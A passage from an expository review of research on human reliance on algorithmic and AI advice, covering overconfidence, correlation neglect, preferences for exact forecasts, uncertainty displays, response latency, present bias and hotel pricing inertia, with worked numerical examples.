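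The stoplight policy replaces the exact probability with one of three signals, like a red, yellow or green light. In the experiment, each signal was the average probability for its group. Statements with a probability below 0.40 appeared as 0.24, those between 0.40 and 0.68 as 0.57, and those above 0.68 as 0.81. Participants did as well with these signals as with exact probabilities, but the signals did not stop them from overriding good advice.

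The predictions were least accurate for people who saw nothing from the model, who did 1.6 points better than predicted. A likely reason is that the statements the model was nearly certain about were also easier for people, so the assumption behind the predictions does not hold exactly.

### Too much faith in oneself or too little in the model

People may give a model too little weight because they doubt it or because they are too sure of themselves. Both lead to the same override, and V(x) can't be used to distinguish the two causes. Participants in the fact-checking experiment were too sure of their final answers. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as definitely true, 16% were false.

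To separate the two causes, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated what participants would have thought without the model, using statements people had checked without seeing its probability. They then compared how people combined their own evidence with the model's probability to how an ideal reasoner would have done it. Ideal reasoning would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting only the tendency to discount the model would have raised it by 0.1 points, and correcting only people's overconfidence in their own evidence by 1.7.

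Reduced effort was not the main cause. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model gave a probability of 1 than when it gave 0.5, but this made their own evidence only slightly worse. The analysis assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and the researchers had not planned it before the experiment.

Overconfidence also fits the earlier experiments by Logg and colleagues. People chose the algorithm less often when the alternative was their own estimate than when it was another person's, although they were equally confident in the algorithm in both cases.

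Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an update of their 2023 working paper. They asked 227 radiologists to diagnose patients from chest X-rays alone or with probabilities from a model that reads X-rays, the patient's clinical history, or both. A diagnosis counted as correct if it agreed with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

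The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their diagnoses on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history did improve them, so the radiologists had useful information that the model lacked. The radiologists moved their own probabilities towards the model's, so they were not ignoring it. Seeing the model's probabilities improved diagnoses when its prediction was close to certain and made them worse when it was not.

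Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky compared the two groups with a formula that economists often use to describe how people combine evidence:

final odds = (model's odds)^b × (own odds)^c.

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If the two sources are independent and true and false are equally likely at the start, an ideal reasoner sets both weights, b and c, to 1. A value below 1 means giving that source too little weight, and a value above 1 means giving it too much. The estimates were b = 0.8 and c = 1.6 for the fact-checkers, and b = 0.26 and c = 0.87 for the radiologists.

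Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that something is true (odds of 4 to 1), and a person's own evidence gives 30% (odds of 3 to 7). The ideal combined answer is 63%, so the person should follow the model. With the fact-checkers' values the answer is 44%, and with the radiologists' values it is 41%. Both would override the model, the fact-checker because they exaggerate their own evidence and the radiologist because they heavily discount the model's.

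Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals tend to know how good they are but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. The national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern, giving little weight to advice from any source. But the two studies also differed in their tasks, their models and how the researchers estimated people's own evidence, so profession is only one possible explanation.

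### Counting the same evidence twice

The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the model's prediction as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a cloudy patch and thinks there is an 80% chance of disease, and the model also gives 80%. If the two estimates were independent, and disease and no disease were equally likely at the start, each estimate would contribute odds of 4 to 1. The combined odds would be 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. If the model's estimate came from the same patch, it adds no information, and the probability is still 80%.

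The radiology team show mathematically that a person whose only error is giving the model too little weight still makes better diagnoses with it than without it, though they gain less than they could. But a person who counts the same evidence twice can do worse with the model than without it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this error "correlation neglect" in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* and include it in a general model of when AI help improves or harms decisions.

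Telling people what a model uses may not be enough to prevent this. The researchers had told the radiologists that the model used only the X-ray and had shown them its output for 50 example patients, which is similar to the information that reduced errors in the demand experiment. The radiologists still gained nothing on average from the model's predictions, though the experiment can't show whether the information helped, because all of them received it. Radiologists can use the fact that a model has not seen the patient's history to decide when to depart from it, but not to work out how much of the model's evidence they have already used.

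The radiology team then worked out who should diagnose each patient, given how the radiologists actually behaved. For most patients, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the model alone. They also found that many more patients would be best served by a radiologist working with the model if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. The fact-checking experiment gave less reason to expect gains from better reasoning. A statistical formula that combined people's final answers with the model's probabilities was right 75.3% of the time, barely better than the 74.9% from dividing the statements.

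### Feedback on one's own record

People who override good advice because they overrate themselves should do so less once they see how well they actually perform. *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies and colleagues, 2024) tested this in an online experiment with 744 workers and 754 managers. The editors of the *Management Science* issue report that 34% of managers let an algorithm make hiring decisions when they had no feedback on their own performance, compared with 50% of managers who received feedback.

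Transparency about the algorithm had little effect in the same experiment, whereas feature transparency had a large effect on demand predictions. One possible reason is that the managers chose between using the algorithm and deciding themselves, so they could not adjust its output. Knowing what an algorithm takes into account is most useful to people who can make such adjustments.

Feedback increased acceptance of the algorithm's good and bad decisions alike. That is an improvement if the algorithm is better than the manager and the manager knows nothing extra about the candidates. If the manager does know something extra, feedback would not help them see which of the algorithm's decisions to accept. It also would not be the obvious remedy for the radiologists, who held a mistaken belief about the model but, on the researchers' estimates, were not overconfident in their own evidence.

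### The same people with a better model

In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky calculated how their results would change if GPT-4o were replaced with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, with web access. They applied the V(x) they had estimated from the 2024 participants to the new model's probabilities for 5,000 of the statements, rather than running a new experiment. The GPT-4o figures below also use these 5,000 statements, so they differ a little from the earlier ones.

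| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the model's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division between model and people | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide under the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People who saw GPT-4o's probability did slightly better than the model alone, but the same behaviour with GPT-5.6 Sol would make them 3.4 points worse than that model alone. Under the best division of statements between people and the model, people still judge about one in seven, but this beats full automation by only 0.4 points before rounding. Most of the statements left to people have probabilities near 0.33 or 0.69, where a person and the model are about equally accurate.

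Under-reliance therefore does more harm when the model is better, because a better model gives near-certain probabilities more often, and people lose the most when they override those. The calculation assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. If they knew the new model was better, they might follow it more closely, and the loss would be smaller.

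The dataset also contains errors that affect the comparison. The researchers checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answer, and judged the official answer wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that the model makes fewer real mistakes than the 86.4% implies.

In 2024, people contributed partly by looking things up, which GPT-4o could not do. GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly about 80% of the time without web access and about six percentage points more often with it. The radiologists' advantage, knowing the patient's clinical history, may last longer because privacy law and practical obstacles make such records hard to obtain for training models.

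## Uncertain outcomes and the wish for a perfect forecast

Some outcomes, such as next quarter's sales or the score of a sports match, depend so much on chance that no model can predict them with near certainty. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity*, argue that people are less willing to use algorithms in these uncertain domains and may reject even the best possible one.

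Their explanation is diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each further unit of error bothers people less than the one before. Going from an exact forecast to one that is off by 2 feels like a large change, while going from off by 10 to off by 12 feels like a small one. People who feel this way may prefer a forecaster who is sometimes exact and sometimes far off to one who is always moderately wrong, even if the steady forecaster has the lower average error.

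### How the worse forecaster can win

Suppose a model is always off by 5, and a person is exactly right half the time and off by 12 the other half. Suppose also that how bad a miss feels is proportional to the square root of its size.

| | Average error | Average felt cost |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6 | ½ × √12 = 1.73 |
| Model in an uncertain domain (always off by 5) | 5 | √5 = 2.24 |
| Model in a predictable domain (exact nine times in ten, otherwise off by 5) | 0.5 | 0.1 × √5 = 0.22 |

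In the uncertain domain, the person's errors are larger on average but feel less bad overall, so people prefer the worse forecaster. In the predictable domain, they strongly prefer the model. A person who still missed by 12 when wrong would have to be exactly right about 94% of the time to match it.

The square root is one case of measuring how bad an error feels by raising it to a power α. The person does better than the model for any α below about 0.79. When α is 1, every unit of error feels equally bad and the model does better, with an average error of 5 against the person's 6.

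Dietvorst and Bharti tested the argument in nine studies with 4,820 participants. People forecast outcomes that were more or less uncertain and chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works. An equation determined some outcomes and others were random, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*. The algorithm always used the best possible strategy, but its forecasts were exactly right less often as uncertainty rose. People then became more likely to choose their own forecasts, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

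In other experiments, participants choosing between two models with the same average performance preferred the one more likely to make a near-perfect forecast, although it also made larger errors. They would also pay more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast than to one with the same expected earnings but without that better chance.

Chance makes an exact forecast less likely for people and algorithms alike, so uncertainty alone gives people no reason to prefer their own forecasts. They must also believe that they are more likely than the algorithm to be exactly right. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* recounts Einhorn's 1986 explanation for this belief, which is that people think algorithms are bound to make errors but humans are capable of perfection.

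Dietvorst and Bharti conclude that better technology will not persuade people to use algorithms in inherently uncertain domains. Their conclusion holds only for uncertainty that no information could remove. If a forecast is uncertain because the model lacks data, more data will make the model's forecasts exact more often, and by their argument people should then use the model more.

### What people want from a prediction

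*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 further studies. In three of them, about 500 people each watched two models make nine or ten predictions, saw the true answers, and then chose one model to make a prediction that set their bonus.

| Model that is sometimes exact | Alternative | Share choosing the sometimes exact model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact 8 times in 9, once off by 9 | Off by 1 eight times, once off by 8 | 87% |
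| Exact 6 times in 9, otherwise off by 3, 7 or 11 | Off by between 1 and 7 every time | 87% |
| Exact 2 times in 10, otherwise off by 4 or 8 | Off by 1 every time | 8% |

In the second row, the bonus rule penalised squared error, which favoured the alternative. Based on the two models' errors, people who chose the sometimes exact model gave up about 6 cents of an expected $1.07. In the third row, most people would not accept large errors in return for two perfect answers in ten, which shows that the wish for exactness has limits.

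The first two rows are weaker evidence for diminishing sensitivity than they seem, because the model that was sometimes exact also had the lower average error in both. People who minded every unit of error equally would have chosen it too.

Another study removed this problem. Its 501 participants learned to predict the output of a "number machine" from three inputs. A random step moved each output up or down by 1. One group could use a model that ignored the random step and was always off by 1. The other group's model guessed the step, so it was exact half the time and off by 2 otherwise. Both models had the same average error and the same expected bonus, but 36% of people chose the first model over their own predictions and 51% chose the second. Participants' own predictions in the practice rounds were off by 1.77 on average, and only 11 people beat the model.

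Dietvorst also had people make predictions themselves. In one study, participants saw 35 flowers, each with zero to five spotted petals, and predicted the number for the next flower. The average was 3.2, the median was 4 and the most common number was 5. Of the participants, 68% predicted 5 or very close to it. Someone whose displeasure grew with the square root of the miss would have predicted 4. By the power formula, predicting 5 requires α below about 0.22, so these answers suggest that people care even less about the size of a miss than the worked example assumes.

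That figure is not a reliable estimate of people's real preferences. Dietvorst uses the formula only for illustration, and participants may have thought he was asking for the most likely outcome. The strength of the effect also varied by task. When people rated predictions of a petal count on a nine-point happiness scale, the first unit of error lowered the rating by 2.30 points and each later unit by at most 0.95. For a die roll, the first unit lowered it by 5.25 points and each later unit by at most 0.20.

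*Understanding When Laypeople Adopt Predictive Algorithms* (2025), another paper by Dietvorst, builds these results into a general account in which experts judge a model by its average error over many cases, while other people count how often it is nearly perfect. In an interview with Chicago Booth, he says this is why people happily use calculators, which are always right, and weather forecasts, which are usually close. He says they abandon the card that shows the best move in every blackjack hand because a player who follows it still loses about as many hands as they win.

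### Judging the algorithm against a goal

People may also reject a model because it falls short of a goal, without considering whether they would do worse themselves. In a study reported by Chicago Booth, people who learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal kept using human forecasts, even when they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst suggests that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better than the human.

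Suppose a manager wants forecasts within 5% of actual sales. The model achieves this 40% of the time and the manager 25% of the time. A manager who asks whether the model usually meets the goal will reject it and go back to their own forecasts, which meet the goal less often. Diminishing sensitivity to error would not lead to this choice if the misses were otherwise similar, because the model is near-perfect more often.

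People can demand much more accuracy from algorithms than they expect to get. In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) surveyed 3,086 people in Germany about algorithms that predict, for example, whether someone will repay a loan or commit another crime. Respondents expected about 20 to 30 mistakes per 100 predictions but would accept 5 to 7.

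The respondents set similar limits for human experts, so they did not simply hold algorithms to a higher standard. But organisations already rely on human experts, so an expert who misses the goal usually keeps making the decisions, while an algorithm that misses it may never be used.

Telling people that an algorithm improves with experience can change what they expect of it. In five paid studies with 1,167 participants, *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found that people used algorithms with a "learning" label more than the same kind of algorithm without one. The label may lead people to hope for near-perfect forecasts later, but it doesn't help them tell which of today's forecasts are good.

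### Mistake or legitimate preference

Dietvorst argues that model builders should take people's wish for exact answers seriously. He told Chicago Booth that many models are consumer products, and that a carmaker does not design a minivan to please racing drivers. A football fan may prefer a forecast of a 3-point win to one of a 2.48-point win, because no team can win by 2.48 points.

The preference makes sense when, past some point, a larger error does no more harm. A traveller who misses the last train by two minutes is no better off than one who misses it by twenty, so a forecast of the journey time that is often exact may be worth an occasional large error. The preference also makes sense when a prediction matters only for the pleasure of being right, as long as the person making the choice is the one who enjoys it.

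Preferring a forecaster who is sometimes exactly right is a mistake when costs keep growing with the size of the error. If every unit of error costs a shop $10, a model that is always off by 5 costs $5,000 over 100 forecasts. A person who is exact half the time and off by an average of 12 the other half costs $6,000.

Even someone who cares only about exact answers can choose badly by overrating their own chance of giving one. With the number machine, people who rejected the model that was always off by 1 at least gained some chance of an exact answer. The other model was exact half the time, and nobody could do better in the long run because chance decided between two equally likely answers. About 49% of the people offered that model still chose their own predictions, which the wish for exact answers can't justify.

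### Known and unknown odds

Economists distinguish risk, where people know the odds, as in roulette, from ambiguity, where they do not, as with demand for a new product. Someone who dislikes ambiguity might avoid an algorithm because they do not know how likely it is to be right, or might welcome it because it draws on more information about the odds than they have.

Some evidence suggests that these attitudes matter. In *Algorithmic appreciation or aversion?*, Schecter, Bogert and Lauharatanahirun (2023) measured people's tolerance for uncertainty and their sensitivity to where it came from, in three tasks with 451 participants in total. Both measures were related to how readily people accepted an algorithm's advice, though results differed between tasks. Overall, people leaned towards the algorithm.

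People's general attitude to risk seems to matter less. In the German survey, it did not predict how many algorithmic errors they would accept. Rebitschek and colleagues also found no signs of diminishing sensitivity, but they asked how many yes-or-no predictions could be wrong, whereas Dietvorst and Bharti studied how far off a numerical forecast could be. The survey therefore does not directly test Dietvorst and Bharti's argument.

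In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) found that people followed an AI's suggestions more often when demand varied more, the opposite of what Dietvorst and Bharti would predict. Participants ran an imaginary bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order, without knowing the odds of different levels of demand. Demand ranged from 450 to 550 loaves in one version and from 50 to 950 in the other. Of the 609 people in the analysis, 516 received an AI's suggestion after making their own estimate and could keep their order or switch. They followed the AI 37.5% of the time with the narrow range and 48.3% with the wide one.

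Altintas and colleagues suggest that people facing large swings in demand became more aware of their own limits. These people also had more to gain from the AI, since following it every time would have raised profit by 27%, compared with 3% when demand was steady. Uncertainty may therefore make people less likely to use a model if they still believe they can predict exactly, and more likely to use it once they see that they can't.

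People who faced wide swings in demand followed the AI more but trusted it less. After the task, they rated their trust in it at 3.82 out of 7, while those with steady demand rated it at 4.82, though both groups had started near 4.4. Dietvorst's account can explain the low trust, because the AI's orders often looked wrong once the day's demand was known, but it does not explain why people followed the AI more.

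### When a model states its own uncertainty

A model's forecast can come with an estimate of how likely it is to be right. If people want exact answers, that estimate might make them less willing to follow the forecast. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, tested this in 12 paid studies with 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted the results of sports matches.

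After making their own predictions, participants saw a best guess from a statistical model or, in two studies, a human adviser. Some saw only the guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also saw an interval, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. People followed the advice about 3 percentage points more often when it came with an interval. The difference was in this direction in 11 of the 12 studies and statistically reliable in seven. In the largest study, with 3,842 people, the rate was 33.1% with an interval and 30.4% without.

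A range may appeal to people who want a forecast to be right, because the true answer is more likely to fall inside a range than to match a single number. Gaertig and Simmons suggest two other reasons. An adviser who claims to know the exact score may not be credible, and people whose own guess falls outside the range may realise that their guess is unreasonable.

The intervals did not direct people towards better advice. In one study, Gaertig and Simmons gave some participants good forecasts and others forecasts with random errors. People followed the good forecasts about 8 points more often, but adding an interval increased how often they followed each kind by the same amount. Participants who saw the model's past results, including its misses, responded to the interval the same way as those who did not.

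This is partly because the interval had the same width for every match within each sports study, so it could not show which forecasts were more reliable. Stated uncertainty can help people choose when to follow a model only if it is higher where the model is more often wrong. In the fact-checking experiment, GPT-4o's calibrated probabilities and the simpler "stoplight" signals both met this condition, and both made people more accurate.

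Language models more often express doubt in words, and the same condition applies. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its user would get 60% right alone. The user accepts the answers given without a caveat and replaces the 30 that come with "I'm not sure" with their own.

| Where the chatbot hedges | Plain answers that are right (of 70) | User's own answers that are right (of 30) | Total |
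|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly where it is wrong (15 of the 30 hedged answers are right) | 65 | 18 | 83 |
| At random (24 of the 30 hedged answers are right) | 56 | 18 | 74 |

Following every answer gives 80, so well-placed hedges help a little and badly placed ones do more harm than no hedges at all.

Chatbots may hedge too rarely. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people read plain statements as confident ones, and that training can reward certainty over accuracy because human raters often prefer answers that sound sure. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research by Xu and colleagues in which people trusted a model more when it expressed medium uncertainty. If that holds generally, chatbots could hedge more without losing users' trust.

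People notice how certain a model is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 200 people rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. They averaged about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low, whether or not they also saw an explanation. The difference was smaller between correct and incorrect advice, with averages of about 5.8 and 5.7. People's confidence therefore varied more with the AI's certainty than with whether its advice was correct, which is a problem when the AI is certain and wrong. The ratings measure only confidence, so they do not show whether people followed the AI more when it was certain.

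An earlier study by D. Wang and colleagues, which Altintas and colleagues cite, found that telling users a model's level of uncertainty slowed them down but did not change their trust or the quality of their decisions. The effect of hedging is harder to establish outside the laboratory. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of real chatbot conversations show what users write next, but mostly not what they believe or later decide.

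## Delay: slow answers, late rewards and late feedback

Delay can keep people from acting on good advice. They may have to wait for the answer, they may have to give something up now for a later gain, and they may not find out for months, or ever, whether the advice was right.

### Waiting for the answer

People use the time an adviser takes to judge the quality of the advice, but they judge humans and algorithms differently. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 participants. In the first, participants imagined that they were university admissions officers consulting a colleague or an algorithm about how well applicants would do. They read how quickly each prediction had come, for example "immediately" or "after a long pause". They rated slow predictions as more accurate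 than fast ones when they came from a colleague, but less accurate when they came from an algorithm.

The two effects differ greatly in size. In a later sales-forecasting study of 486 people, slowness raised a colleague's rating from 3.34 to 4.85 on a seven-point scale and lowered the algorithm's from 4.91 to 4.69. Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but 81% thought that forecasting sales was difficult for a person, and 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. Effort is reassuring when a task seems hard, but participants who thought the algorithm had worked harder did not rate its forecast as more accurate.

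Another study tested whether people would act on this clue with money at stake. Two hundred people in Britain and the United States saw an algorithm's predictions for 12 real football matches, each with a response time of about 1 to 3 seconds or about 11 to 13. They then chose three predictions and earned 5 pence for each one that came true. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of their choices, compared with about half if they had ignored speed. The researchers had assigned the response times at random, so choosing fast predictions did not lower participants' earnings on average, though it may have kept them from using better reasons to choose.

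Being slow seems to hurt an algorithm more than being fast helps it. People were more likely to turn to a colleague instead when they knew the algorithm was slow. They were about equally likely to do so when they knew it was fast and when they knew nothing about its response time. The penalty for slowness also grew with experience. People who saw only slow football predictions gave ratings 0.4 points lower for the first prediction, and 0.8 points lower for the twelfth, than people who saw only fast ones.

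Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, found that slower responses from an algorithm could improve how people used its advice. In simple visual recognition tasks, participants followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less when the algorithms responded more slowly. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

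This is consistent with the finding that people distrust slow algorithms, because the participants experienced delay differently. Those in the studies by Efendić and colleagues read about a delay, so they could draw conclusions about the algorithm but had no extra time to think. Park's participants sat through the delay. A delay can therefore lower people's opinion of an algorithm, whether its advice is good or bad, and still help them tell good advice from bad. Designers who force a pause before showing advice are trying to help people judge it.

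### Slow and instant chatbots

A short wait can improve people's opinion of a chatbot's answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 240 Americans to use a chatbot for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a colleague. The chatbot's first word appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the rest followed at a fixed speed. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11), and less useful than those who waited 9 seconds.

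The wait did not reliably change how much people trusted the information, how many questions they asked or how often they copied the chatbot's text. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the chatbot was thinking or processing, and 14% suspected a technical problem.

A display of "thinking" can have a similar effect. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that gave advice on habits and difficult feelings. Before giving advice, it showed some users a short statement for five seconds, such as an aim to give guidance based on evidence. Users who saw no statement described the chatbot as unengaging and making little effort. Those who saw a statement about expertise found it competent and trustworthy. The statements described aims and contained no reasoning, so users could not use them to check the advice.

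Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found a much larger effect for answers that appear all at once. They used records from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots the same question and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site sometimes reused the same chatbot's earlier answer to the same question, and a random draw decided when. A fresh answer typically took about four seconds to appear in full, while a reused one took about a third of a second.

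Chen and colleagues found that visitors choosing between a reused answer and a fresh one picked the reused one 22% of the time. Among 265 answers that received votes in both forms, the same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters more often described the instant version as superficial or incorrect.

In 324,029 conversations on the site, some answers were slower than usual because the companies running the chatbots were busy. These slower answers did not get detectably more votes. Doubling the wait lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23%, and most of the drop came in the slowest fifth of conversations.

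How hard people think the task is may explain these mixed results. In two small experiments, Efendić and colleagues told participants that some predictions were easy, with nine or ten pieces of information available, and that others were very difficult, with only one or two. For difficult predictions, people rated slow answers as more accurate, with no reliable difference between answers from a colleague and those from an algorithm. For easy ones, slowness lowered the rating in one experiment and made no difference in the other. If people think advising a friend is hard for a chatbot, a few seconds' wait should help, as Tan and colleagues found. If they think a sales forecast is a simple calculation, the same wait may look like a fault.

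This explanation is plausible but untested across the studies, which also differ in whether people read about the delay or experienced it, and in whether they gave ratings or votes. Chen and colleagues suggest that text may also be easier to follow when it appears at a readable pace, but their data can't separate this effect from the impression of effort. Voting for one of two chatbots also differs from following advice, so the results don't establish that people would reject instant advice about their own decisions.

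Delay was unrelated to quality in most of these experiments, so reacting to it could only mislead people. Outside the laboratory, it can be informative. Reasoning models take longer because they do more computation before answering, which often makes their answers better. Someone who has learned to prefer a chatbot's slower mode is using a valid clue, but will be misled when the delay comes from a busy server.

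### Paying now for a gain later

Acting on a recommendation often takes effort or money at once and pays off later. A budgeting app may recommend a cheaper insurer, which means an evening of paperwork now and savings next month. Economists often describe how people weigh such choices with a formula called quasi-hyperbolic discounting:

value today = u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

Here u₀ is the benefit or cost that comes now, u₁ is the one that comes a period later, and so on. The number δ reduces the weight of a benefit a little more for each period of waiting. The number β reduces the weight of everything that comes later by the same proportion, however far away it is. If β is below 1, the person has present bias, an extra preference for the present over every later time.

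Suppose switching insurer costs 10 on the day and returns 14 a month later. With β = 0.6 and δ = 1, every later cost or benefit counts for 60% of its size.

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Switch today | −10 + 0.6 × 14 = −1.6 |
| Switch next week | 0.6 × (−10 + 14) = +2.4 |
| Never switch | 0 |

The person agrees with the recommendation and plans to follow it next week. When next week comes, the burden of switching is immediate again, switching that day is worth −1.6, and waiting another week looks best. Someone who does not foresee this can postpone the switch forever while sincerely intending, each week, to make it the next. A survey asking whether they accepted the advice would count them as persuaded.

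Committing in advance changes the result. Suppose the person books an appointment with a broker for next week and agrees to pay a fee of 2 on the day if they miss it. When the day comes, switching is worth −1.6 and missing the appointment is worth −2, so they go. The appointment is worth 2.4 when judged today, so a person who knows their own habits would accept the fee. An appointment they could cancel for free would not work, because cancelling would be worth 0, which is better than −1.6. People who wrongly expect to switch next week anyway see no reason to commit, although they need the commitment just as much.

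A deadline alone does not help in this example, because switching is still worth −1.6 on the last day and the person lets the date pass. It would help if the cost were 8 instead of 10. Switching today would then be worth 0.4, but switching next week would look worth 3.6, so the person would wait until the deadline and then switch. With the cost at 10, a deadline can work if part of the gain comes sooner. If the insurer pays 5 of the 14 on the day of the switch, switching that day is worth −10 + 5 + 0.6 × 9, or 0.4.

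There is very little direct evidence that present bias makes people ignore a model's recommendations. To find it, researchers would have to measure people's present bias and compare it with how often they follow advice, or offer them binding commitments and see who accepts. The clinical studies at Penda and in the American heart trial did neither. Doctors in the heart trial complained about the extra half-hour phone call, but they may just as easily have been objecting to the workload.

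Several other causes also produce inaction, and they call for different remedies.

| Why the person does not act | What they intend | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | To act soon | A binding commitment, or an earlier gain |
| Fixed effort larger than the gain | Not to act | Less effort, or a larger gain |
| Limited attention | Nothing, because they have not considered it | A reminder that they notice |
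| Difficulty judging a later gain | They are unsure | Experience, or more time to think |

Some economists argue that much of what looks like present bias arises because later gains are hard to picture or calculate. People who undervalue a later gain for this reason don't have a self-control problem, so a commitment device wouldn't help them.

### How an AI adviser can make a delay feel longer

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Time is shrinking in the eye of AI*, found that people advised by an AI made more impatient choices than people advised by a human. They propose that an AI adviser makes people think of fast processing, which makes the wait for a later gain seem longer.

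In one experiment in *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (Petrova, 2026), participants imagined booking a holiday through a travel specialist or a chatbot, and everyone waited 20 seconds for a reply. Before seeing their travel options, they chose between a $30 rebate immediately and a $35 rebate in four weeks. People using the chatbot chose the $30 significantly more often and said four weeks felt further away.

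The difference disappeared when the researchers said the AI was designed to spend extra time on its analysis. In another experiment, the difference appeared after a 15-second wait but not when the advice came immediately. It also disappeared when they gave the date of the rebate, such as October 17, instead of describing it as "one month" away.

A delay that feels longer than it is could change a decision even without present bias. Suppose the value someone places on a gain falls by 20% with each month of waiting. A gain of 14 in a month is worth 11.2 now, which justifies a cost of 10. If the month feels like two, the gain is worth about 9, which is too little to justify the cost.

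However, the participants in the rebate experiments were not deciding whether to follow the adviser, so the effect on adherence is an inference. The researchers also compared car loans from LendingTree, whose algorithm selects loan offers, with loans across the industry. LendingTree's customers chose shorter loans, as the theory predicts, but people who borrow through an online platform may differ from other borrowers in many ways. Anyone who designs advice about later gains can at least take the easy precaution of giving a date instead of an interval.

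### Hotel managers who leave prices alone

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) provides field evidence on effort and attention from nine small hotels that bought pricing advice from a European company. The company's algorithm recommended a price for each room type and arrival date, and the hotel's manager decided whether to use that price. The data included almost 6 million daily records over about 14 months.

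The recommended price for a given room and date changed about once a week, but managers changed the actual price only about once every 35 days. If the recommendation had not moved since the last update, the chance that a manager changed the price on a given day was below 1%. If it had moved by more than 10%, the chance was above 11%. When managers did change a price, they copied the recommendation exactly in about 84% of cases, and in 95% when the recommendation had moved by more than 10%.

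Measured adherence depends heavily on which decisions are counted. It looks very high among price changes, but on most days managers left the price unchanged, so the price they charged often differed from the one the algorithm recommended.

Changing a price takes about the same effort whether the change is small or large, and this explains much of the behaviour. The hotels are mostly family businesses, where pricing takes up a small part of the manager's week. Accepting a set of recommendations takes one click, while typing in different prices means opening other screens. Managers leave a price alone when a small change would gain them little, and accept the recommendation when it is for a large change. Garcia and colleagues model one penalty for paying attention to prices and another for thinking them through, but they can't tell from the data whether these penalties reflect time, mental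 effort or something else.

Larger recommended changes led to more copying. This is unusual, because people discount extreme claims in standard economic models of advice. Other field studies that Garcia and colleagues cite also point to effort and inertia. At a large fashion retailer, the number of prices managers had to set strongly affected whether they followed an algorithm's recommendations. Reluctance to change plans was a major obstacle among older people choosing health insurance with an algorithm's help.

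Prompts can help when people fail to act because they aren't paying attention. Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, studied an automated adviser for employee savings plans that alerted investors when their portfolios had drifted too far from the agreed mix of assets. Investors could ignore the alerts. Those who used the service kept their portfolios closer to the target, although people who sign up for it may already be more attentive.

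### Why advice may exaggerate

When hotel managers typed in their own price, they moved it by only about 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation. Garcia and colleagues conclude that managers expect the algorithm to exaggerate. They attribute the exaggeration to the fact that changing a price takes managers effort but takes the algorithm's designer none, so the designer wants more frequent updates than managers find worthwhile.

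Suppose the best price is 10% above the current one, and the hotel's loss from a wrong price is the square of the percentage gap. If the price stays the same, the hotel loses 100. If dealing with prices takes the manager effort worth 110, an honest recommendation of 10% leads to no change. If the manager believes a recommendation of 12%, the loss from leaving the price alone appears to be 144, so the manager clicks to accept. The price ends up 2% too high, and the hotel loses only 4. The hotel's revenue improves, but the manager is worse off, having spent effort worth 110 to avoid a loss of 96.

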